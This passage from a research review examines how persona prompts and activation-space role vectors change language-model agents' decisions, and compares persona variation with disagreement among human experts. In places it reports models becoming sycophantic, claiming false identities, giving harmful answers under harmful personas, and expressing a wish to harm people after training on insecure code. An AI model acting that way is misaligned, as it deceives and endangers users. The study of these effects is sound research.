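Agents reached almost no deals, and research performance fell sharply in three of the four models. In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues argue that rudeness within a team does less harm to coding because a program has to satisfy the same formal rules however the agents writing it talk to each other.

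This is plausible, but the lack of a significant difference in coding is weak evidence that coding was unaffected. Milestones fell in three of the four models, and the interval for GPT-4o is wide enough to include a large decline. A small pilot also counts against the idea that code protects the team. When the researchers made only the second agent disagreeable, Grok-3's coding milestones fell to 7.1 and DeepSeek's to 5.3, lower than when the whole team was disagreeable. If the formal rules of code were enough protection, one disagreeable agent shouldn't have lowered the scores so much.

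In bargaining, the word "uncooperative" might have worked as an order to refuse. To check, the researchers told another group of agents to keep proposing prices but never accept an offer. GPT-4o agents with the disagreeable persona moved from their opening price in 90% of runs, close to the 95% without a persona, compared with only 63% for agents told never to accept. The disagreeable agents were evidently still haggling, though they almost never closed a deal.

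The opposite persona, a very agreeable one, raised the share of deals to 71% with GPT-4o, 60% with Claude and 26% with DeepSeek. In bargaining, each persona therefore shifted the share of deals in the same direction in all three models.

### A refund dispute and a museum fire

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) used the same personality prompts in small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a museum fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The agent's partner never had a persona. Only the refund dispute and the museum fire gave the two a decision to agree on.

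| Trait | Dispute: high | Dispute: low | Fire: high | Fire: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

Agreeable agents reached agreement more often in both settings, but the effects of extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism reversed between the two. Han and colleagues compare this to how people express a trait differently depending on their goals.

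That may be right, but the reversals may also be due to chance. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, as it would be with ten conversations per condition. If so, each reversal depends on a one-conversation difference in one of the two settings. The largest gap in the table, for neuroticism in the fire task, would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which isn't strong evidence among ten comparisons.

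The agents' language was much more stable across the four settings than their agreements were. In all four, agents with high agreeableness used positive emotion words more than twice as often as agents with low agreeableness.

### Rewording the persona

Keluskar and colleagues also tested a milder prompt that described agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o reached a deal in 16% of negotiations with this prompt, compared with 1% with the original hostile wording, but still made fewer deals than it did without a persona. In all three bargaining models, the effect was in the same direction but smaller. Part of the original result therefore came from the hostile adjectives. However, a candid person needn't be unkind, so the milder prompt may describe a different personality.

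Closer paraphrases are a better test of wording. In *THEATRON*, a trading simulation by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), agents read prices, news and company filings for one stock over 102 trading days and chose each day whether to buy, hold or sell. Each agent had an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following persona, or none. The researchers also wrote two equivalent descriptions of each persona. Across four models and two stocks, the difference between personas was larger than the difference between paraphrases in 15 of 16 comparisons.

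The direction of the effect was predictable for two of the three personas. With every model and both stocks, overconfident agents held less often than agents without a persona, by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. Herd-followers were 32 to 67 points more likely to trade in the direction of the latest price change. Loss aversion changed the agents' trades, but the researchers found no reliable sign of the expected tendency to hold more often after a loss than after a gain.

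The personas also still differed from the no-persona condition with a biotechnology stock, and with Apple stock in a later period, when its price rose 30.5% after falling 17.4% in the earlier period.

Two studies of culture and language also found differences that generally kept the same direction when the prompt changed. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave a model Saudi and American personas and asked it about cultural values. The difference between the two nationalities had the same direction in all eight versions of the request. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice a model gave while playing a speaker of a language with advice it wrote in that language. For 14 of 17 language features, the difference had the same direction with all three versions of the persona, although its size varied. The other three differences weren't significant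 to begin with.

Individual answers are far less stable. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave 41 personas about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. The last column below shows how many questions a persona missed in at least one setting, out of those it answered correctly in at least one other.

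| Model | Average accuracy | Typical change between two settings, in points | Correct in some settings but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | Over 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 52.8% |

Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy typically changed by only one point, yet it sometimes got wrong more than half of the questions it could answer. The last column is a strict test, because one wrong answer in 48 settings is enough for a question to count as sometimes wrong. An agent with an independent 98% chance of answering correctly in each setting would be right in all 48 only 38% of the time. With 12 settings instead of 48, the figure for Qwen2.5 7B falls to 43.9%.

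Rewording the question caused more instability than rewording the persona or changing the temperature. Instability was similar across groups of personas, including a group made up of the persona "a human" and a condition with no persona, so it seems to be mostly a general weakness of these small models.

In every model, the most and least accurate personas also changed between a setting the researchers had identified as stable and one they had identified as unstable. We should expect this when 41 personas have nearly the same accuracy, because tiny changes can decide which ranks first. A developer who picks the top-ranked persona may be picking one that happened to do well with one prompt.

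Adding more information to a persona can matter more than rewording it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single attribute, such as tolerance for risk, changed a model's preference between two answers. When they put the attribute inside a full personal profile, only 2% to 10% of its effect remained. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the loss may differ in a finished chatbot. The result still suggests that we can't predict the effect of a detailed persona by adding up effects measured one attribute at a time.

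### Changing the model

The strongest effects tend to keep their direction in other models. In the surgical experiment by Bai and colleagues, this was true of the effects of the autocratic and avoidant chairs. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) repeated some comparisons between simulated users on GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most differences had the same direction in all three, but the results of a task about a breakfast stop depended on the model. The researchers chose which comparisons to repeat, so these may have held up better than typical ones would.

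A persona can shift two models' decisions in the same direction and still produce very different behaviour. In the trading simulation, the overconfident persona made both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini hold less often than they did without a persona, as its name suggests. Gemini bought Tesla shares on all 102 days in all five runs with the basic prompt, so a user could predict its next trade from the persona alone. A user could hardly predict GPT-5.4-mini's next trade that way, and the returns from its five Tesla runs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

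Zhou and colleagues tested more formally whether persona effects carry over between models, using seven families of small open models and 57 attributes. They used the effects in one model to predict those in another, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming personas have no effect and 1 is perfect. The typical score was 0.47. Persona effects in different models therefore have a good deal in common, but measuring them in one model is a poor substitute for measuring them in the model a developer plans to use.

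Rankings were again less consistent across models. *MatrAIx* (2026) ranked groups of simulated people by their results on various tasks with GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. The rankings from two models agreed in direction in 14 of 22 comparisons, and the median rank correlation was 0.29. If the directions were random, at least 14 comparisons would agree about 14% of the time. The clearest exception was a task using the financial software OpenBB, where all three models ranked four groups in the same order on trust.

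How much the model matters also depends on what researchers measure. In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona accounted for 92% of the variation in responses to personality questionnaires and the model for 0.3%. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), persona accounted for 6% of the variation in how much agents commented on posts when four models took part, and the model for 32%. Any model can answer a questionnaire by repeating its persona text, but that text may never mention the habits that affect how much an agent comments.

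## What happens inside the model when it is given a role?

A role prompt changes the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and the change is consistent enough for researchers to isolate. When they add this change to the model's computation without the prompt, some models sound more like the role, though usually no more than they do with a role prompt. Most of this research measures how well an answer fits the role rather than which option an agent chooses, so it gives only indirect evidence about why an agent given the role of a cautious surgeon chooses to operate less often.

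### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer calculates new activations from them. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a score for each possible next token.

Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers, which we could plot as a point on a graph. They might be (2, 5) when the model answers a question about contracts by default, and (5, 9) when it answers as a lawyer. For a question about cooking, they might be (10, 1) by default and (13, 5) as a lawyer. The points for the two questions are far apart, but the lawyer role moves both by the same step, 3 across and 4 up, and this step is a direction in activation space.

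Real steps vary from question to question, so researchers average them:

role vector = average of (activations under the role prompt − activations under the default prompt)

Both activations in each pair come from the same question, so the subtraction removes most of what the question contributes. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can also inject a vector, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes.

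### Six occupations in two small models

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues calculated role vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an athlete, a cashier and an administrative assistant. The models answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields, so that a lawyer's vector wouldn't simply represent the subject of law.

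The vectors passed three tests. They were stable, with cosines of about 0.9 or higher across 30 separate calculations of each vector. They were separable, with the mergers lawyer and the law professor about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. They were also fairly consistent across fields. In Qwen, a role's vector from its own field had an average cosine of 0.79 with its vector from other fields, compared with 0.37 between different roles. In Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55, and the cashier was often mistaken for another role.

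The researchers then injected the vectors. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and a language model gave it full marks for fitting the role. The table shows success rates for Qwen at temperature 1.

| Condition | Role's own field | Other fields | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 18.9% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Vector only | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Role prompt only | 80.0% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
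| Prompt and vector | 80.0% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

The vector raised the success rate by 22.8 points, while a random vector of the same size had no detectable effect. But the vector never outperformed the role prompt, and it did much worse than the prompt on questions from the role's own field. Their overall results look close because five-sixths of the questions came from other fields.

Llama's vectors were also stable and separable, but they added at most 7.0 points, and the prompt did about 20 points better. A vector for answering in French also failed on Llama, although it worked on Qwen, so the problem isn't specific to roles. A vector can evidently identify a role reliably without giving researchers much control over the model.

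The activations also revealed roles that the answers barely showed. On questions outside a role's field, no condition had a success rate above about 36%, yet the vectors from those questions still matched the right role for all six roles in Qwen and five in Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues conclude that the role was present in the model even when its answers didn't clearly show it. However, the role prompt was still in the model's input when they recorded the activations, so some of what they detected could be the model's representation of the prompt, which need not affect what it writes or decides.

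### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the model's average activations for answers that show a trait and for answers that don't. A role vector instead compares a role with the model's default.

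*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that injecting these vectors produces the matching behaviour, and that both system prompts and further training can strengthen them. This suggests that telling a model to be sycophantic and training it to be sycophantic work partly through the same internal change.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and looked for the direction in the models' activations that accounted for most of the variation between roles. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The models' default character, the Assistant, was close to the consultant end. They define the Assistant axis as a model's default activations minus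 its average activations across the roles.

Moving a model along this axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen. After the researchers moved it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Moving models towards the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

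A model's behaviour depends on which role it plays as well as how far it has moved from the Assistant, its default. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### How roles fade

Models tend to follow an assigned role less closely as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that chatbots drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds. They attribute this partly to attention decay, meaning that the model draws less on the system prompt as the conversation grows. In the study of fictional characters by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models with personas became more like models without them over more than 100 rounds. These conversations fitted well within the length the models could process, so the prompt was still part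 of their input.

Researchers can use injection to test whether attention decay alone makes a role fade. The vector is added at the same strength to every new token, so an injected role shouldn't fade if attention decay is the only cause. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations of 30 turns per condition and scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role.

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
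|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector only | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

Injected roles also faded, so attention decay is probably not the whole explanation. They faded less than prompted roles, as attention decay would predict, but in Qwen the difference in the rate of decline could be due to chance, and in Llama the injected role started low, so it had less room to fall.

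Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant axis depended mainly on the latest user message. Practical requests kept models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. This could explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. If so, personas are hard to keep during ordinary work, since most of an agent's messages are practical.

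An agent can also lose its role suddenly. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had included the persona text only when a session started, not when it resumed. In a reconstruction with one or more automated status checks before a user's message, 37 of 40 sessions without the text showed a fault, such as treating Paul as a third party. None of the 20 sessions that included the text on every turn showed a fault.

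The conversation history still contained information about Paul, and it sometimes kept the role going. When a rich conversation with a person came just before the persona text disappeared, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. But an agent could sound normal without having kept the role. Of the 18 agents that had gone wrong and then seemed to recover, only 1 answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, while all 17 agents that had kept the persona text did. Neither this experiment nor the 30-turn conversations tested whether the agents' decisions changed as the role faded.

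### From sounding like a role to choosing like one

A few experiments measure choices, but they use traits instead of occupations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from the model's altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas. The model was asked to divide $100 with another player who had no say. It gave away $15 on average without the vector and $55 when the vector was added at high strength. This shows that an internal change can alter a decision without any change to the prompt. But some of the answers used to build the vector were about giving to others, so giving is the behavior we would most expect it to change.

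Their forgiveness vector moved the model's language and its choices in opposite directions, which shows why role-like language is a poor substitute for measuring choices. In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, strengthening the vector led a language model rater to score the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model trusted the other player with less money. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and proposed a cautious transfer of around $30.

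*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared injection with persona prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the agent chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. A player who cares only about the average payout should switch to the gamble once the prize exceeds 100 tokens, so the switching point shows an agent's attitude to risk. Across this and three other tasks, injection often worked better than a basic persona prompt, but its advantage narrowed when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The occupational vectors had no such advantage, perhaps because a trait like risk-taking is simpler than an occupation, although the models and methods also differed.

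*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses another method, activation patching, on pairs of prompts that differ only in the persona. The model answers a question correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other. The researchers copy part of the activations from the correct run into the incorrect one and measure how much the correct answer's score changes. The same method could show which parts of a model are responsible for an avoidant persona's effect on the decision to operate.

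### Three accounts of why a role changes a decision

Three accounts of how a role affects a model make different predictions. The model may follow the persona text as instructions. It may instead imitate how people like the persona behave in the texts it learned from. Or any role may move the model out of its usual state, with side effects that depend little on which role it is.

| Test | Following instructions | Imitation | General state |
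|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the prompt doesn't mention | Little change | Changes to match how such people are portrayed | Changes in similar ways for most roles |
| An invented job title with no description | Little effect | Little effect | Much the same effect as a real job |
| New training texts that portray surgeons as reckless | No effect | Surgeon persona takes more risks | No effect |

Finding a role vector can't settle the matter, because every account requires the prompt to change the activations somehow.

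Following instructions is clearly part of the explanation. The surgical chairs' behavior changed more when their prompts contained rules than when they contained only traits, and personas carry over to new tasks best when their wording points to an available action. But traits alone still changed how often the chairs operated. A model could treat "you are anxious" as an instruction to act like an anxious person, but following it would require information about how anxious people act, so imitation would also be involved.

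The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the most developed version of the imitation account. According to this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence includes surprising effects of training. For example, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training made a malicious character more plausible. The effect disappeared when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

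The most relevant evidence for role prompts is an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training text that describes a character can therefore change how a model plays that character. However, responding in German is much simpler than exercising a surgeon's judgment.

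A model can imitate a persona without repeating remembered answers. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop reproducing particular rude answers. Afterwards, it reproduced much less of their text but was almost as rude as before.

Some results fit poorly with the idea that models imitate characters. When models played students from poorer families, they did at least as well on maths questions as when they played richer ones, unlike real students. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can try to simulate a character and fail because of its limited abilities. This plausibly explains many odd mistakes, but it also makes the account harder to disprove, because a failed prediction can always be attributed to the model's limited abilities. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

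The Assistant axis is the best evidence for a general state. The drop in constraint-following across eight models is also consistent with one, since it occurred with many different professional roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that between 36% and 84% of each role vector, measured by squared length, lay along a direction shared by all six roles. But in Qwen, injecting the shared part alone raised the success rate by only 4.4 points, compared with 16.9 points for the part specific to each role.

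That seems to count against the general-state account, but it was not a fair test of it, because success meant sounding like one particular occupation, and a change common to all six could hardly achieve that. A better test would inject the shared part and count how often the model broke a word limit or changed its decision on a fixed case. If the shared part had as much effect as a full role, that would strongly support the general-state account. If only the role-specific part changed decisions, the explanation would have to be how the model interprets each role.

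## How do differences between personas compare with differences between human experts?

Human experts who see the same case can disagree as much as agents with different personas do, but usually in a different way. A persona tends to shift an agent's decisions in one direction, whereas two experts can be equally cautious on average and still disagree about many individual patients. So far, agents given personas modelled on real people have been poor at predicting what those people decide.

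### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a hundred surgeons and a hundred agents with surgeon personas read the same patient notes and choose from the same treatments. The simplest comparison is how often two members of the same group disagree. Equal rates would be weak evidence that the groups are similar, because the agents could disagree about patients on whom the surgeons are unanimous. The differences should also have the same direction, so if orthopaedic surgeons join vertebrae together more often than neurosurgeons do, orthopaedic personas should do so more often than neurosurgeon personas. The hardest test is whether each persona predicts the choices of the surgeon it describes better than the average surgeon's choice would.

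The surgeons also need to see some patients twice, because people change their minds between viewings, much as a model's answer changes between runs. No persona can predict the random part of those changes. Each study so far meets only some of these conditions.

### How much experts disagree

In *Indication Variability in Degenerative-lumbar Spine Surgery* (2018), 52 orthopaedic surgeons and 50 neurosurgeons from four countries chose treatments for the same five written cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.13 among the orthopaedic surgeons and 0.04 among the neurosurgeons, so surgeons within each specialty agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

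The surgeons disagreed much more on some cases than on others. For a narrowed spinal canal, American surgeons mostly proposed relieving the pressure on the nerves, while the Europeans were more divided and more often proposed fusion (joining vertebrae). For a curved spine in an older patient, surgeons in every country were split.

*To fuse or not to fuse* (Debono, Lonjon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 515 surgeons in 16 countries about three cases in which a patient's herniated disc had come back. When the patient had leg pain but no back pain, 86% chose to repeat the disc operation. Opinions on the other two cases varied widely. Orthopaedic surgeons proposed implants significantly more often than neurosurgeons, but age, type of practice and number of operations per year made no significant difference.

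Results like these provide a benchmark for personas. On these cases, changing the specialty in a surgeon's persona should change the choice of procedure, but changing the age should have little effect. If a "young surgeon" persona operated far more aggressively than an "old surgeon" persona, the difference would reflect a stereotype.

In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the autocratic chair made the same choice as the chair without a persona 63% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 62% agreement, given how often each chair chose each option, so kappa is close to zero. One persona can therefore reduce agreement to about the level found among neurosurgeons, although the comparison is rough because the patients and treatment options were different.

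The chairs differed in a consistent direction, with the autocratic chair operating more often in every case where it could. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls this kind of difference level noise, as when one judge consistently gives longer sentences than another. In pattern noise, a judge is harsher than colleagues on some defendants and more lenient on others. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* describes both as important parts of the total scatter. Econlib quotes the book's conclusion that most noise comes from how particular judges treat particular cases. A persona that makes an agent generally bolder reproduces only level noise.

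Surgeons can also agree about the evidence and still choose differently. In *Range of surgical strategies for individual adolescent idiopathic scoliosis cases*, eight surgeons classified the curves of teenagers' spines with high agreement (kappa 0.78 to 0.87) but planned different operations. For one type of curve, an average of 46% would have operated from the front.

*Study Finds Spine Surgeons Agree on When to Perform Surgery*, in Becker's Spine Review, reports a survey in which surgeons agreed more about whether to operate than about which procedure to use. Similarly, nearly all the chairs in the simulated department intended to operate eventually but differed on what to do first. When the surgeons repeated the survey, they changed 17 of 96 recommendations, or 18%. Two runs of the chair without a persona differed 35% of the time, but the chair's options were different from the surgeons',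 so this doesn't show that the model is less consistent than a surgeon.

In *Inter-rater and Intra-rater Reliability in the Radiographic Diagnosis of Growth Arrest*, surgeons looked twice at X-rays of 39 children's fractures, in a different order each time. Kappa between surgeons was about 0.2 in both rounds, but the average surgeon's kappa with their own earlier answers was −0.05, which is no better than chance. This is odd, because anything in an X-ray that leads different surgeons to the same diagnosis should also lead one surgeon to it twice. The interval for self-agreement runs from −0.31 to 0.21, so the true figure may well be higher.

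Experts in other professions disagree a great deal too. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit of an insurance company whose underwriters priced identical policies. The median difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55% of the average of the two, roughly the difference between $800 and $1,400. Claims adjusters differed by 43%. Executives in various industries had expected about 10%.

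Discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement between experts. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the risks that infections posed to sihek, a rare kingfisher, before its release into the wild. For the infection they disagreed about most, their best guesses differed by 151% on average. Between the two rounds of estimates, disagreement rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

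### Pacifists and sociopaths in a 2024 wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of simulated and real experts, based on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the study, 214 people with national security expertise played the crisis as a game in 48 teams. Over two moves, each team chose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or imposing a particular rule for using a new AI-enabled weapon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times in each setup. A single model wrote the discussion among six players and then chose the team's actions.

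At first glance the models did fairly well. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. (These counts show only where the researchers found no significant difference, so some of the matches may be loose.)

The players' descriptions included details such as age, gender and profession, and changing the mix of backgrounds made no significant difference to any action. The researchers then described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and again found no significant difference in any model. With 80 games per setup, they could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in how often teams chose an action, but we would expect pacifists and sociopaths to differ by much more.

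Differences between the human teams did persist across moves. This table shows how often a team was aggressive in the second move, depending on what it did in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 |

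Human teams that began cautiously were much more likely to stay cautious. Teams simulated by GPT-4 came close to matching this pattern, but those simulated by the newer GPT-4o did not. The simulated discussions were also unrealistic. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion.

These results are mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and one model simulated the whole team, which probably made the players' differences easier to smooth over. In the simulated surgical department, where the chair had its own prompt and made the decision, the autocratic and avoidant personas differed by 91 points on operating immediately.

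Nobody seems to have repeated the pacifist test with current models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated nuclear crises with newer models and saw parallels with the strategic "personalities" described in an earlier study, including a ruthless Gemini and a flexible Claude. However, those differences are between models rather than between personas on one model.

Giving a persona military experience doesn't reliably make it better at strategy. In one ranking from *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025), the persona of a blogger who spreads vaccine misinformation scored 28.3, and that of a retired naval officer scored 28.1. A retired Navy veteran was among the lowest-rated personas.

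### Six security professionals and their simulated counterparts

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tried to simulate particular people. They surveyed two managers, two analysts and two specialists who work in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Six models then answered the same questions while playing six matching personas, which specified details such as role, industry and size of organisation. Each model did this ten times.

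The simulated experts' answers had little in common with those of the real experts, and the similarity was zero for most models. Answers also differed between models given the same personas. The human experts disagreed with each other too, so there was no consensus to compare the models against.

The researchers conclude that models are useful for trying out a questionnaire but can't replace experts. That seems right for this kind of survey, which asked how far the respondent's centre had adopted AI and how its performance had changed. The real analyst was reporting facts about a particular hospital that a model couldn't get from a persona like "analyst at a hospital". A mismatch in their answers is therefore little evidence of whether the two would make the same decision from the same information.

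The setup may have lowered the models' performance in other ways. One prompt asked for all six experts at once, as in the wargame. The models included GPT-4 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For questions that allowed several answers, the main analysis kept the exact combination a model gave most often, which can magnify small differences between runs.

### Two annotators and their doctoral theses

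*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison because its experts and models labelled the same text. Two education researchers sorted 825 remarks by tutors into categories such as giving a hint or praising effort. They disagreed on 336 and then settled each one by discussion.

The team tried to recreate those discussions with two GPT-4o agents. Each agent started with one expert's original label, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree. In one condition, each agent also had a persona drawn from its expert's doctoral thesis. The debates reached the experts' final label in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without.

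That difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the personas did harm. Neither result is impressive, because tossing a coin would have been right half the time if the experts always settled on one of their two original labels. Each debate required a choice between two reasonable positions, and a thesis may contain little information about which expert gave way on a particular remark, or why.

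The team also had GPT-4o label all 825 remarks from scratch with each persona. The two personas disagreed on 110 remarks (13%), while the experts they were based on had disagreed on 41%. One persona's labels matched the experts' consensus 40% of the time and the other's 41%, and having the personas debate their disagreements didn't raise the match above 41%. The researchers didn't compare each persona's labels with its own expert's original labels, which would have been the most direct test of the personas.

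Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the persona. Across four models, agreement (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 between different persona conditions on the same model, but 0.48 to 0.64 between different models given the same expert's persona. Using several models would therefore produce more varied opinions on these remarks than using several personas, though the opinions wouldn't necessarily resemble the experts'.

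Even without personas, models can resemble experts in how they disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students repeat yes-or-no text classification from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of rules increased agreement within both groups.

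This suggests that much of the disagreement among careful annotators comes from unclear texts and rules rather than from who the annotators are, so we shouldn't expect personas to explain that part.

### Why simulated experts vary too little

The thesis personas disagreed about a third as often as the experts they were based on. Simulated people in other studies also tend to vary less than real ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and human answers in four public datasets, mostly of surveys and social science experiments. In three of them, the typical spread of the simulated answers to a question was 49% to 63% of the human spread. In the fourth, a political survey, it was 99%.

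Using more models doesn't necessarily restore the missing opinions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same grading rules and reference answers. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as a panel of three leading models did.

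On the third question, the rules didn't cover how to grade a correct conclusion that left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently gave scores in the stricter examiner's range.

The minority here is one examiner marking a few answers to one question, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. None of the models had a persona. A persona such as "an examiner who insists on the exact statute" might well reproduce the strict grades. But someone would have to know that this view exists to write it into the prompt, so a panel of simulated examiners would be of little use for discovering it.

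Models are also poor at giving different answers from one another when rewarded for doing so. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. One condition rewarded two players for giving the same answer, and another rewarded them for giving different answers.

| Reward | People gave the same answer | Copies of one model gave the same answer |
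|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Choosing at random would solve the second task almost completely, because two players who each pick a random letter match only 1 time in 26 (3.8%). The models' written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer would be best, but that doesn't help if both copies then choose the same one.

The models agreed less when the researchers gave them personas based on the human players' characteristics, paired different models or raised the temperature. These changes made the models better at differing and worse at matching. People were still better at differing than pairs of different models, and better even than models run at extreme temperatures. Personas can therefore add some variety, but a panel of ten personas may not be as varied as a panel of ten people.

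### Matching a group without matching its members

A model can reproduce the difference between two groups and still predict individuals' decisions barely better than chance. In an invented example, 60% of orthopaedic surgeons and 40% of neurosurgeons would fuse a patient's vertebrae. Personas modelled on each of these surgeons choose fusion at the same rates, so they reproduce the 20-point gap. But if the personas that choose fusion are random within each specialty, a persona matches its own surgeon only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

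Predicting individual surgeons' choices can conflict with reproducing the gap between specialties. We would predict individuals better if every orthopaedic persona chose fusion, the majority choice in that specialty, and every neurosurgeon persona chose the other option. These predictions would be right 60% of the time, but they would make each specialty look unanimous and widen the gap between them from 20 points to 100.

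The same reasoning applies to the immigration agents, whose gap was 72% of the gap between human research teams, and to the bargaining agents with survey-based personas. Neither result means that an agent could predict what a particular team or person would do.

Ahn and colleagues separate these kinds of success by splitting each person's answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's usual deviation + person's deviation on this question + noise

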